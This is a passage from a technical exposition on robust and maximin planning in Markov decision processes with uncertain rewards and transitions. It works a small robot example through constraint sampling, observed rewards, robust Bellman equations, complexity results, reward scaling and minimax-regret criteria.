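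The approximate dual still has |S||A| inequalities. Constraint sampling keeps only a random selection of N of them. This works because at most n of the sampled inequalities determine a corner solution, where n is the number of unknowns. Suppose the solution determined by a particular n of them violates more than a share η of all the inequalities. The probability that the other N − n samples include none of the violated inequalities is at most (1 − η)^(N−n). Multiplying this by the number of ways to choose n inequalities out of N bounds the probability that the procedure returns such a solution. With 50 unknowns, 40,000 samples and η = 1%, the bound is less than one in a hundred million, however many states there are.

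But the remaining 1% may be the inequalities that matter. Dropping an inequality effectively forbids the corresponding action. For the robot, dropping the inequality for leaving Home lowers the program's value from 6/5 to 0, so the value is no longer an upper bound either. The sample should therefore come from states and actions that a good policy would visit, which the designers may not know beforehand.

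Neu and Okolo avoid random constraint selection by assuming a core set, a small number of state-action pairs whose features can be averaged, with suitable weights, to approximate the features of any other pair. The objective then needs visit counts only for the core set. If the weighted averages are exact, and the rewards and transition probabilities are exactly linear in the features, the reduced program keeps the original solutions. Neu and Okolo call this linearity a very strong condition that practical problems often don't meet, and their algorithm also works when it holds only approximately. The algorithm finds a near-optimal policy with a number of simulator queries that is polynomial in the size of the core set, the number of features, 1/(1 − γ) and the desired accuracy. The guarantee is for one reward function, so a maximin version would need its own proof. Finding a core set is also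 difficult. Neural networks can replace hand-chosen features, as in methods that learn a max-min policy together with the dual weights.

### When transition probabilities come from samples

So far the transition probabilities were known. Suppose instead that the designers have a simulator, which returns a random next state for any state and action they ask about, and that they know the m reward functions, each with values between 0 and 1. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, asks how many queries they need in order to have a policy within ε of the best for every weighted average of the rewards, without querying the simulator again. Up to logarithmic factors in the other quantities, the answer is

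|S||A| H³/ε² × min{|S|, log(em)}, where H = 1/(1 − γ).

Wang proves that this many queries are enough and that, in the worst case, no method can use fewer. Earlier bounds for this setting grew in proportion to m. With 1,000 reward functions, log(em) is only about 8. The other factors matter more: halving ε takes four times as many queries, and going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 takes 1,000 times as many. The formula shows how the number of queries grows, but it isn't a guide to how many to plan for, because the constant in the proof is 2²⁰, about a million.

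The procedure queries every state-action pair equally often, estimates the transition probabilities from the results, and solves the estimated MDP for any requested weights. One of its two versions rounds the mixed reward to a nearby one from a finite set before solving the MDP.

This bound does not apply to maximin, because Wang allows a different policy for each set of weights, and the policies that achieve the upper bound are deterministic. For the worst-case mixture of the robot's rewards, always staying fully meets Wang's requirement but guarantees no reward.

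The result does supply the near-optimal policy that step 2 of the single-oracle algorithm needs for any mixture that comes up. Because one dataset works for all mixtures, the algorithm can choose later mixtures based on earlier results. Each upper bound becomes looser by ε. The algorithm also needs the K returns of every policy on its list, which the designers have to get by simulating the policy.

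Estimating a policy's returns takes relatively few runs, because the rewards are known and each run gives the discounted reward under every candidate. With γ = 0.9 and 92 candidates, about 1,650 runs of one policy estimate all 92 returns to within 0.5, out of a maximum of 10, with 95% confidence. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of K, the number of candidates, and does not depend on the number of states.

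## When does the program no longer describe the agent's problem?

The linear program describes an agent that never sees its rewards, follows one fixed plan, and acts in an environment whose transition probabilities the designers know exactly. Many agents break at least one of these conditions. Seeing rewards can raise the return the agent can guarantee, and repeatedly revising the plan can lower it. Uncertain transitions cause the most serious problem, because returns are then no longer linear in anything the designers control.

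### An agent that sees its rewards

The robot's guarantee of 6/5 assumes that it never finds out what it has earned. Suppose instead that it can read its reward after every step. If it stays once, it reads 1 under A and 0 under B, so it knows which candidate is right. It should then stay forever under A and leave under B, so it has to compromise between the two candidates only at the first step.

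Let x be the probability that the robot leaves at the first step. Under A, it earns 2 if it stays and nothing if it has left, for a return of 2 − 2x. Under B, leaving at once earns 3 and leaving one step later earns 3/2, for a return of

3x + (3/2)(1 − x) = 3/2 + (3/2)x.

The two returns are equal when 2 − 2x = 3/2 + (3/2)x, which gives x = 1/7 and a guarantee of 12/7. A higher x lowers the return under A and a lower x lowers the return under B, so no policy guarantees more. A robot that knew which candidate was the true reward before it started would guarantee 2, so reading the rewards closes almost two thirds of the gap between 6/5 and 2.

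An agent gains more from seeing its rewards when the run is longer. Grand-Clément gives an example with one state and two actions, where the first action gives reward 1 under one reward function and the second gives reward 1 under the other. An agent that doesn't see its rewards can guarantee an expected return of at most 1/(2(1 − γ)). An agent that sees them can choose its first action by a fair coin toss, then keep that action if it gave reward 1 and switch otherwise, which guarantees 1/2 + γ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9, these guarantees are 5 and 9.5, and the maximum possible return is 10.

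A larger linear program covers this case if the readings are exact. It has a separate copy of each state for every set of candidates that the readings could leave possible. In the robot's problem, Home has three copies: one where both candidates are possible, one for A alone and one for B alone. Staying in the first copy adds to the visit counts of both others, because the robot continues in one if A is right and in the other if B is. The return under a candidate is the total reward from the copies whose set contains that candidate. The constraints and returns are linear in the visit counts, and the solution for the robot is again 12/7. But K candidates have 2^K − 1 nonempty subsets, so ten candidates could require 1,023 copies of the state space.

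### Why mixtures remove the gain

Adding every weighted average of A and B to the list changes the answer for an agent that sees its rewards, but not for one that doesn't. An opponent can now choose the worst-case mixture, 3/5 of A plus 2/5 of B, as the reward function. This mixture gives 3/5 for each stay and 6/5 for each step at Site. After staying once and seeing a reward of 3/5, the robot knows the reward function exactly. This doesn't help, because staying forever and leaving at once both earn 6/5 from Home, so no policy can guarantee more than 6/5.

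Grand-Clément proves that, for any convex, closed and bounded set of reward functions, some stationary policy has as high a guarantee as any policy that reacts to the rewards it sees. The proof uses the saddle point. If the true reward function is the worst-case one, even an agent that knew it from the start could not earn more than the maximin value.

The theorem is only about the guarantee, so it would be a poor reason to hide the rewards from the robot. A robot that stays once, reads its reward and then does whatever is best also guarantees 6/5 over all the mixtures, but it earns 2 if the truth is A and 3/2 if the truth is B. The maximin policy from the linear program earns exactly 6/5 under every mixture, so the robot that reads its reward does better under every mixture except the worst one, where the two earn the same.

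Designers whose agent sees rewards have to decide whether the candidate reward functions form a list or a convex set. For example, the candidates are a list if one of two customers placed the order and the robot doesn't know which, but they form a convex set if the penalty for delay could be anything from 1 to 5.

### Noisy readings and hidden states

A noisy reading may not rule out any candidate reward function. The agent then has to track how likely its whole history is under each candidate. This makes the task a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives only signals about the current state. The hidden part of the state is which candidate is correct.

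*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) studies the worst case over a finite list of such models, which may differ in their rewards, transitions and signals. One motivating case is the protection of an endangered bird species, where experts disagree about the model. The paper adds the model's identity to the state, so the opponent chooses a model by choosing where the process starts. The algorithm computes the returns of many deterministic plans from every possible start, then uses a linear program to find the best probabilities for choosing among the plans.

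These problems are much harder than the original one. Brice, Cano and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, prove that deciding whether some policy guarantees a given total reward over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time, which includes all of NP. The same is true for a POMDP with a single known model, so planning for the worst of several models adds little difficulty. This is because a random choice among at most n deterministic policies is enough for n models, and an algorithm can construct these policies one action at a time, storing only their returns.

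Brice and colleagues cite a proof by Madani, Hanks and Condon that no algorithm can exactly solve every infinite-horizon POMDP, with or without discounting. Discounting does make approximation possible, because rewards far in the future add little to the total.

Replacing the opponent with known probabilities for the models doesn't make planning easy either. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (2024) considers an agent that sees the state but not which of several MDPs it is in, and notes that computing the best policy is PSPACE-hard even if the agent knows all the MDPs and their probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs* (2021) covers the special case where only the rewards differ between the MDPs and the agent must learn them from experience. For two reward models, it gives a method that needs a number of practice runs that grows with the squares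 of the numbers of states and actions.

### Changing the plan midway

Return to the robot that doesn't see its rewards. It follows the maximin policy, tosses its coin and stays. Suppose it now reconsiders, with the same aim of making the lowest return over the whole run as high as possible. It has earned 1 if A is right and nothing if B is, which it can work out without seeing either reward. Write b′ for the leave entry counted from the second step on. Later rewards count half, so the returns for the whole run are

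1 + ½(2 − 2b′) = 2 − b′ under A, and ½ · 3b′ under B.

They are equal at b′ = 4/5, so the robot leaves with probability b′/(2 − b′) = 2/3, rather than the 1/4 in the original plan. If it stays a second time and reconsiders again, B is so far behind that the robot leaves for certain.

| Stays so far | Earned if A is right | Chance of leaving, original plan | Chance of leaving, revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|
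| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 3/2 | 1/4 | 1 |

A robot that always revises in this way has a leave entry of 1/4 + (3/4)(2/3)(1/2) + (3/4)(1/3)(1/4) = 9/16. Its returns, calculated before the start, are 7/8 under A and 27/16 under B. Its guarantee has fallen from 6/5 to 7/8, although each revision raised the lowest return over the whole run, calculated at the time of that revision.

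Random choices protect the robot because the opponent picks a candidate without seeing how the coin falls. The revised calculation is mistaken because it takes the minimum again after the coin has come up "stay", as if the opponent could see the result and then switch to B. In the sensor problem of McMahan and colleagues, the adversary places the sensors beforehand, so the robot would be guarding against a switch that can't happen. The result of the robot's own coin toss also gives no evidence about which candidate is right.

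The robot should change its behaviour when it gets new information, such as a demonstration that rules out B halfway through a run. The robot that reads its rewards also changes its behaviour, but it does so by following a plan that accounted for the possible readings from the start.

### Where the agent might have started

Counting only future rewards avoids this error if the robot is certain to start at Home. In that case, whenever it is at Home, the remaining problem is identical to the original one, so it again chooses to leave with probability 1/4. If the robot is equally likely to start at Home or at Site, the maximin policy is never to leave Home, which guarantees 1. But a robot that solves the program again from Home leaves with probability 1/4, and that policy earns only 3/5 under A, averaged over both starting places.

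Grand-Clément's two-state example, in which an agent's best action in one state depends on where it might have started, shows how this happens. Only the first action counts, because γ = 0. An unknown number t between 0 and 1 determines the rewards:

- In the first state, one action pays 1 − t and the other pays −1.
- In the second state, a safe action pays 0 and a risky one pays 2t − 1.

An agent that starts in the second state should avoid the risky action, which pays −1 if t = 0. Now suppose each start has probability 1/2. The agent takes the better action in the first state and the risky action in the second with probability z. Its expected return is

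½[(1 − t) + z(2t − 1)],

which equals (1 − z)/2 at t = 0 and z/2 at t = 1. The best choice is z = 1/2, with a guarantee of 1/4, whereas never taking the risky action guarantees 0. The risky action works as insurance, since it pays well exactly when the first state pays badly.

No policy is therefore optimal for every start distribution, though a single policy can still be optimal from each state separately. Here that is the policy that never takes the risky action, which guarantees 0 from either state. The conflict appears only when the start is random, because an agent that lands in the second state then has a reason to regret taking the risky action as insurance.

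Game theorists call a plan subgame perfect if it stays optimal at every point the game could reach, including points the plan avoids. Grand-Clément compares this with being optimal for all start distributions at once. Ordinary MDPs always have such policies, but maximin problems may not, so the maximin guarantee is useful only if the agent will stick to its policy.

The easiest way to keep the agent to its original plan is to compute the policy once and fix it before the run. An agent that must plan while acting can solve the program from the original start distribution each time, instead of from its current state. Giving the agent the worst-case mixture as its reward function would not keep it to the plan, because every policy has the same expected return from Home under that mixture.

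### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

Suppose the door at Home can jam, so that each attempt to leave succeeds with probability p. If the robot tries to leave at every step, its return under B is 6p/(1 + p). This is 2 for p = 1/2 and 3 for p = 1, but for p = 3/4 it is about 2.57, not 2.5, the average of those two returns. The return is not linear in p because the door can jam several times in a row, so the chance that the robot is still at Home after three attempts is (1 − p)³.

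The flow constraints contain the transition probabilities, so the same policy produces a different list of visit counts under each candidate model. A program could include one list per model, but it would also have to require that all the lists come from the same policy. For two models, with visit counts μ_1 and μ_2 and total visits m_1 and m_2 to each state, this means

μ_1(s, a) m_2(s) = μ_2(s, a) m_1(s)

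in every state the agent may reach, and these equations multiply unknowns together.

Even maximizing the average return over several models becomes difficult, because averaging two transition tables gives a third environment whose returns are not the average of the first two. *Multi-model Markov Decision Processes* (Steimle, Kaufman and Denton) shows that finding the policy with the best weighted average return is NP-hard. The paper's application is preventing heart disease, where published studies give conflicting estimates of risk. *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models of the Parameters* (Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues) solves such problems by searching through deterministic policies, and explains how to adapt the search to the worst case. The single-oracle algorithm has no direct equivalent here, because its second step needs an ordinary MDP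 that represents the mixture of models.

### Why memory may help

With uncertain transitions, an agent may learn which model is right from the states it reaches. In an example from Grand-Clément, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state with reward 1, the other to a bad state with reward 0, and both states lead back to the start. Action 1 leads to the good state under the first model, and action 2 does under the second.

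The best memoryless policy chooses by a fair coin toss on every visit, which guarantees γ/(2(1 − γ²)), or 1/3 for γ = 1/2. An agent with memory can toss the coin only on the first visit, see the result, and then always make the right choice. This guarantees γ(1/2 + γ²/(1 − γ²)), or 5/12 for the same γ.

The advantage disappears if the true model can lie anywhere between the two models, for the same reason as with mixtures of A and B. The opponent can choose a model in which both actions lead to the good state half the time, and then observation doesn't help.

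### Which versions are NP-hard?

A stationary policy's guarantee over K candidate models is easy to check by evaluating the policy under each one. Finding the best policy is hard even with only two models and with randomisation allowed, as Li's reduction from Partition shows for policies that depend on the state and the time.

If the possible transition tables form a polytope, even checking one policy is NP-hard. Grand-Clément adapts a proof based on the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a network has a round trip that visits each point exactly once.

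1. The points of the network are the states, and the agent has no choices to make. It starts at a home point, which pays 1 per visit, and the other points pay nothing.
2. The opponent chooses the transition probabilities along the network's links. The probabilities arriving at each point must add up to 1, like those leaving it.
3. Under this rule, the agent is back home after n steps or fewer on average. The lowest return the opponent could hope for is 1/(1 − γⁿ), which requires the agent to come home after exactly n steps every time.
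4. This is possible only if the network has a round trip through all n points.

The problem may be easier for uncertainty sets of other shapes. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the hardness proof they examine needs a polytope with many constraints, so it doesn't apply when the only restriction is a limit on the total size of the error over the whole table. They develop methods for evaluating policies in that case.

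### Rectangular sets

The usual remedy is to let the opponent choose separately in each state. A set of transition tables is s-rectangular if any choice of probabilities for one state can be combined with any choice for the others. It is (s, a)-rectangular if the choices are also independent across the actions in a state. The set in the proof above is not rectangular, because the rule about arriving probabilities links different states.

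Rectangularity brings back dynamic programming, the method of solving a problem by working out a value for each state. An opponent who can choose freely in every state has no reason to accept a loss in one state to gain in another. It can lower the value of each state separately, as if it were solving an MDP of its own. If an s-rectangular set is also convex, closed and bounded, the best guaranteed value of each state therefore satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

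v(s) = max over π(·|s) of min over P_s of Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P_s(a, s′) v(s′) ].

Here P_s ranges over the allowed transition probabilities out of state s. Each sweep of value iteration with this equation multiplies the largest error by at most γ. A single stationary policy achieves the values in every state, so it is optimal from every start distribution and the agent does not need to commit to it.

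If the set is not convex, the equation gives only the best guarantee that a policy without memory can achieve. In the example with the good and bad states, the set is s-rectangular but contains just two models, so it is not convex. The equation gives 1/3 there, while an agent with memory can guarantee 5/12.

Now let the robot have one known reward function, which pays 1 for each stay and 3 for each step at Site, and let p be anywhere from 0.6 to 1. Site is worth 6. The opponent always chooses p = 0.6, since Home is worth less than Site, and the equation becomes

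v(Home) = max{ 1 + ½ v(Home), ½ [0.6 × 6 + 0.4 v(Home)] }.

The solution is v(Home) = 2.25, and the robot tries to leave at every step. If p could be as low as 0.4, trying to leave would be worth only about 1.71, so the robot should stay, which is worth 2.

According to *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Suilen and Pérez, 2026), deterministic policies are enough for (s, a)-rectangular sets. For s-rectangular sets, the best policy may have to randomise.

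Assuming rectangularity makes the policy more cautious. The robot could guarantee nothing if its rewards at Home and at Site varied independently. The same problem arises with transition probabilities when one cause, such as bad weather, affects many states together. Kumar and colleagues compare a ball of possible errors with the smallest box around it. In ten dimensions the ball fills about 0.25% of the box, and most of the box lies near its corners, where many errors are large at once.

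### Rewards and transitions together

Even with rectangular uncertainty, the problem may be intractable if rewards are also uncertain and depend on the next state. Grand-Clément proves that evaluating a policy is then NP-hard even for an s-rectangular polytope, and credits OpenAI's ChatGPT with finding the proof. In the proof, the agent makes one move to a random point j of a network, and the opponent chooses the probability x_j of each point. The agent's penalty for landing on j is the total probability of j's neighbours. The expected penalty is therefore a sum of products of pairs of probabilities, and Motzkin and Straus showed that its maximum is 1 − 1/ω, where ω is the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to each other. Finding ω is NP-hard. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, the robust Bellman equation works for convex s-rectangular sets.

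### A linear program for robust MDPs

A linear program exists for (s, a)-rectangular sets, but the ordinary dual program doesn't extend to them directly. The ordinary dual minimises values subject to Bellman inequalities, and with an opponent each inequality contains a product of an unknown transition probability and an unknown value. Maximising the values instead requires at least one action in each state to satisfy its inequality, which linear constraints can't express.

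Zhong and Ye (October 2026) get around this by writing an algorithm, robust policy iteration, as one program. Robust policy iteration evaluates a policy against its worst case, switches to the best actions and repeats. The program contains a copy of the variables for every round, and its single objective weights earlier steps far more heavily than later ones, so the optimal solution must carry out the steps in order. The last round yields the exact values and all the optimal stationary policies. The sets may be any polytopes with rational coefficients, and they may link the reward for an action to its transition probabilities.

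The number of rounds is 1 + N_a T, where N_a is the number of state-action pairs and T is the smallest whole number with γ^T < (1 − γ)/2. For a robot with three state-action pairs and γ = 1/2, this is ten rounds. T grows to 29 for γ = 0.9 and 528 for γ = 0.99. For a fixed γ the program has polynomial size, but its weights are too large for practical use. Even with ten rounds, the largest weight is a large whole number raised to the power 48, while ordinary solvers work with about sixteen digits. Designers should run policy iteration itself.

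Several papers of 2026 also bound how long policy iteration takes at a fixed discount factor:

| Paper | Month | (s, a)-rectangular sets covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L_∞ Robust MDPs* | January | Limit on the largest change in any probability | Strongly polynomial |
| Suilen and Pérez | April | Any polytope | Polynomial |
| Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* | May | Adds a limit on the total change | Strongly polynomial |
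| Zhong and Ye | October | Adds separate bounds on each probability, weighted total change, and Wasserstein sets, which limit how far probability moves between states | Strongly polynomial |

Asadi and colleagues also found that when the size of a change is measured by its Euclidean length, exact evaluation is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number. Researchers have sought a polynomial-time algorithm for that problem since 1976.

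Zhong and Ye proved that any linear program can be rewritten as one of their robust MDPs with a fixed discount factor. A strongly polynomial algorithm for all these MDPs would therefore also give one for linear programming. Whether linear programming had such an algorithm was still an open question in October. OpenAI's algorithm of 24 November settled it, and applying that algorithm to Zhong and Ye's program solves every MDP in the class in strongly polynomial time.

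If γ is part of the input, a polynomial-time method would also solve parity games, which are played on graphs, in polynomial time. Whether that is possible is a long-standing open problem. For s-rectangular sets, the best policy may also need irrational probabilities. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and γ = 1/2 in which the best policy takes one action with probability √3 − 1, about 0.73. A linear program with rational coefficients always has a rational solution if it has any, so no such program can produce this policy directly.

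### Keeping the list of reward functions

None of these robust methods handles the robot's original problem with a door that may jam, because a list of reward functions is not rectangular. Designers can still solve the original linear program with their best estimate of the transitions and subtract an allowance for errors. Suppose that for each state and action, the absolute errors in the transition probabilities add up to at most ε, and that rewards span a range of W. State values then differ by at most W/(1 − γ), so one step's error changes the expected future value by at most γεW/(2(1 − γ)). Adding this up over the run, every policy's return under every candidate moves by at most

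γεW / (2(1 − γ)²).

With ε = 0.02, the robot's guarantee of 6/5 falls by at most 0.06. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the same errors raise the bound on the fall to 99 out of a possible 100, so the designers would need far better estimates.

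## Is the worst case the right thing to optimise?

Even with exact transition probabilities and a correct list of candidates, the linear program maximises only the lowest return. It ranks a policy with returns of 1 and 1 above one with returns of 0.99 and 100. Siddique and colleagues make the same criticism of policies that serve several users, where raising only the lowest utility often gives inefficient results overall.

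Maximin gives a worst-case guarantee without requiring probabilities for the candidate reward functions, which suits problems where an opponent picks the reward function or where nobody could justify particular probabilities. Huang and colleagues see this as an advantage over inverse reward design, which estimates a probability distribution over the true reward from a designer's proxy and then plans cautiously.

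### The units can decide the policy

The maximin policy depends on the scale and zero point of each candidate, though Grand-Clément notes that neither affects the optimal policies for a single reward function. Suppose the designers multiply every reward under B by 10. The robot's returns are then 2 − 2b and 30b, where b is the leave entry of the occupancy measure. These are equal at b = 1/16, so the probability of leaving at each step falls from 1/4 to 1/31. If the designers instead subtract 1 from the reward under B at every step, the return under B falls by 1/(1 − γ) = 2, from 3b to 3b − 2. The returns are then equal at b = 4/5, and the robot leaves with probability 2/3 at each step.

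The table shows these cases with two ways of normalising the rewards. The returns are in the original units.

| Rewards that enter the maximin program | Chance of leaving at each step | Return under A | Return under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/4 | 6/5 | 6/5 |
| B multiplied by 10 | 1/31 | 15/8 | 3/16 |
| B lowered by 1 per step | 2/3 | 2/5 | 12/5 |
| Each candidate's returns rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 3/2 |
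| Each reward table scaled to Euclidean length 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2 |

Someone who is free to set the units of each candidate reward function can make almost any sensible policy maximin. If a weakly Pareto optimal policy has a positive return under every candidate, dividing each candidate by the policy's return under it makes the policy earn exactly 1 under all of them. A policy with a better guarantee would have to earn more than 1 under every candidate, which weak Pareto optimality rules out, so the chosen policy is maximin in the new units.

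### Is there a neutral scale?

Rescaling each candidate's returns to run from 0 (the worst attainable) to 1 (the best attainable) removes the dependence on units and constants. It requires solving two ordinary MDPs per candidate. But the answer then depends on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the robot could also leave Home for a pit and stay there for ever, earning −3 per step under B and nothing under A. The worst return under B drops from 0 to −3, so the rescaled return under B becomes (3b + 3)/6. The robot never goes to the pit, but its probability of leaving for Site falls from 1/3 to 1/5.

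Scaling each reward table to length 1 has a similar weakness, because the length depends on how finely the designers divide the world into states. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) scales the weights on its reward features to length 1, on the grounds that scaling a reward function doesn't change its optimal policy. That is a good reason when inferring rewards from an expert's behaviour, but the method also compares returns across reward functions, and the argument doesn't settle how to do that.

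If the candidates are guesses about what one person wants, that person can help to fix the scale. The designers can choose two outcomes, such as an hour's delay and an on-time delivery, and keep the value of each the same across all candidates. They can then work out the other rewards by asking the person about trade-offs. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) suggests the standard gamble, in which the person chooses between a certain outcome and a lottery. This still assumes that the two reference outcomes matter as much under one candidate as under another, but the person can at least say whether that seems right.

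When the candidates stand for different people's aims, such questions can't settle how to scale them against each other. Each person's choices between lotteries determine that person's scale only up to a zero point and a unit, so they don't show whether a gain of 1 for one person matters as much as a gain of 1 for another. Giving everyone the same range treats one person's mild preference for a paint colour as equal to another's strong preference for not being hurt. Equal ranges may be a fair rule for a vote among equals, but choosing them is a moral choice, and the designers should present it as one.

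The same difficulty affects language models trained for the worst-off group, as in *MaxMin-RLHF*. Comparisons between two answers to the same prompt reveal only the difference in their scores. A reward model fitted only to such comparisons therefore has an arbitrary zero point, and someone has to set it before taking a minimum across groups.

People who know the rule may also misreport their rewards, because maximin favours those who appear badly off. If B stands for one person's wishes and that person reports rewards at a tenth of their true size, the robot leaves with probability 10/13 instead of 1/4.

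### One implausible candidate

The program treats every candidate equally, however unlikely it is. Suppose an engineer adds candidate Z, under which Site is contaminated. Z gives a reward of 1 for each step of staying and −3 for each step at Site, so its return is 2 − 5b. Everyone agrees that Z has about a one in a thousand chance of being right. The maximin policy now equalises the returns under Z and B at b = 1/4, so the robot leaves with probability 1/7, and the guaranteed return falls from 6/5 to 3/4.

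The worst-case mixture puts 3/8 of the weight on Z and 5/8 on B. The designers consider Z a one-in-a-thousand possibility, so a weight of 3/8 is a good reason to look at it again. A candidate with a low weight can still have a large effect. If Site's reward under Z were −300 per step, the robot would leave with probability 1/304 and the guarantee would be about 0.02, yet Z's weight would be only 3/305, or about 1%. The reliable check is to remove each candidate with positive weight in turn, solve the program again, and see how much the policy and the guarantee change.

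Designers should have a better reason for removing a candidate than that it is inconvenient. A candidate about contamination may be what they wanted protection against. But some extreme candidates are only side effects of how the designers built the set, for instance when it allows every uncertain reward to take its lowest value at once. To avoid such excessive caution, Mannor, Mebel and Xu designed a model with a budget, which Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke apply to low rewards. Mannor and colleagues showed that the best randomised policy is still efficient to compute with this budget when only the rewards are uncertain.

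### Minimising regret instead

A policy's regret under a candidate reward function is the best attainable return under that candidate minus the policy's own return. A minimax-regret policy minimises its largest regret across the candidates. Regan and Boutilier trace the criterion to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it.

For a finite list the program hardly changes. Solve one ordinary MDP per candidate to get the best returns V_1, …, V_K, then minimise ρ subject to the flow constraints, μ ≥ 0 and

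ρ ≥ V_k − Σ_{s,a} μ(s, a) r_k(s, a) for every candidate k.

The robot's best returns are 2 under A and 3 under B, so its regrets are 2b and 3 − 3b. The larger regret is smallest when the two are equal, at b = 3/5. The robot then leaves with probability 3/7 at each step, and its largest regret is 6/5. Its returns are 4/5 under A and 9/5 under B, so it guarantees 4/5, compared with 6/5 for the maximin policy.

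Regret is also a sum over visits. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) proves, for problems that end at a goal, that a policy's regret is the expected total shortfall of its actions relative to the best action. The flow constraints give the same result with discounting. Under A, the robot's shortfall is 0 for staying and 2 for leaving. Under B, it is 0 for leaving and 3/2 for each stay. A maximin solver can therefore compute the minimax-regret policy if the designers replace each reward table with the negatives of these shortfalls.

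The argument for regret is that a policy should be penalised under a candidate only if another policy would have done better under it. If we add a candidate that gives zero reward everywhere, every policy's guarantee becomes 0, so the maximin program can't distinguish between them, while the regret program still returns b = 3/5.

The choice between maximin and minimax regret matters when the designers learn the reward set from demonstrations. When the robot watched an expert leave at once, the constant reward function kept the demonstration from improving the maximin guarantee. Every policy has zero regret under that function, so the demonstration can help if the designers minimise the largest regret instead. It moves the minimax-regret policy from b = 1/3 to b = 2/3 and reduces the largest regret from 2/3 to 1/3.

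Minimax regret also has weaknesses. Adding a constant to a candidate no longer changes the policy, but scaling its rewards does, and in the opposite direction from maximin. If B's rewards are ten times as large, the minimax-regret robot leaves with probability 15/17, whereas the maximin robot leaves with probability 1/31. A person can therefore gain influence by exaggerating their rewards. Including candidate Z still moves the policy towards staying, from b = 3/5 to b = 3/8.

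The best return under a candidate may also come from an option that the policy never takes. Suppose the robot could leave for a depot that pays 4 per step under B and −100 per step under A. The minimax-regret policy never goes there, but the depot raises the best return under B to 4, which raises the robot's probability of leaving for Site from 3/7 to 2/3. Under maximin, an option that the policy doesn't use never changes the answer.

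### The cost of regret, and what it is good for

For a reward polytope, the regret program is much harder to solve than the maximin program. The opponent chooses both a reward function and a rival policy, so its objective contains products of unknowns, and duality no longer turns its problem into a few extra linear constraints. Xu and Mannor (2009) prove in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* that finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard when the rewards are uncertain.

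Regan and Boutilier generate reward functions on demand, as the double-oracle algorithm does, but each new one is the function under which the current policy has the most regret. The program that finds it needs a binary variable for every state-action pair, which limits exact solutions to small problems. Letting these variables take fractional values gave errors well under 10% on average in their tests.

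They wanted regret mainly for choosing which questions to ask. Their procedure asks the user whether a reward is at least some number. It picks a reward that is still very uncertain and that either the current policy or the opponent's rival policy collects often. On random problems with 50 unknown rewards, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions on average. About two thirds of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained at that point, because most of it didn't affect the choice of policy.

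In a second test, which allocated computing resources to servers, the regret method queried 12% of the 900 reward entries, while a version based on maximin queried 68%. This comparison disadvantages maximin because each reward had its own independent interval, so the maximin policy depended only on the lower limits. An uncertainty set that linked the rewards would have been a fairer test.

Recent work applies regret to environments that also differ in their transitions. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) considers a rescue team that learns the layout of a disaster area shortly before starting. The team can prepare only a few plans, so the task is to choose k deterministic policies such that one of them is always good enough.

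This is NP-hard even for k = 1. The proof turns each clause of a logical formula into an environment. Each state stands for a variable, the two actions stand for "true" and "false", and the agent earns a reward once its choices satisfy the clause. A policy with zero regret in every environment exists exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole formula.

Their exact search algorithm had the lowest regret of the methods tested on 11 of 13 problems when only one policy was prepared (k = 1). It proved its answer optimal on nine, while an earlier exact method did so on three. Across the benchmarks, regret fell most when a second policy was added, and in two of them the second policy removed it completely. Two policies would also be enough for the robot, since it could stay under A and leave under B. Designers who can find out the true reward function just before the run may therefore gain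 more from a second policy than from any change of criterion. In the machine maintenance benchmark, only the costs vary, so a linear program can find a single randomised policy with the least regret. With 501 states, four actions and 18 candidate reward functions, the program has about 2,000 unknowns.

### Measuring against an expert

Sometimes the designers care less about the best possible return than about doing at least as well as a human. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, maximise the smallest margin over the expert. Their program maximises t subject to the flow constraints, μ ≥ 0 and

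t ≤ Σ_{s,a} μ(s, a) r_k(s, a) − E_k for every candidate k,

where E_k is the expert's return under candidate k, estimated from demonstrations. The result is never negative if the estimates are exact, because the agent could copy the expert. As with maximin, the guarantee also covers every weighted average of the candidates. Solving this program was up to a hundred times faster in their experiments than an earlier algorithm that solved one MDP after another.

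Huang and colleagues' two routes show how the three criteria differ. The expert's top route scores 100 and 70, and the bottom one scores 90 and 90.

| Criterion | Top route | Bottom route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest return | 70 | 90 | Bottom |
| Smallest margin over the expert | 0 | −10 | Top |
| Largest regret | 20 | 10 | Bottom with probability 2/3, for a largest regret of 6.7 |

The agent that measures its return against the expert's rejects a change that would lower its return by 10 under one reward function and raise it by 20 under the other. This makes sense if someone will blame the agent for doing worse than the expert, but much less sense if the expert was only a source of evidence about the rewards.

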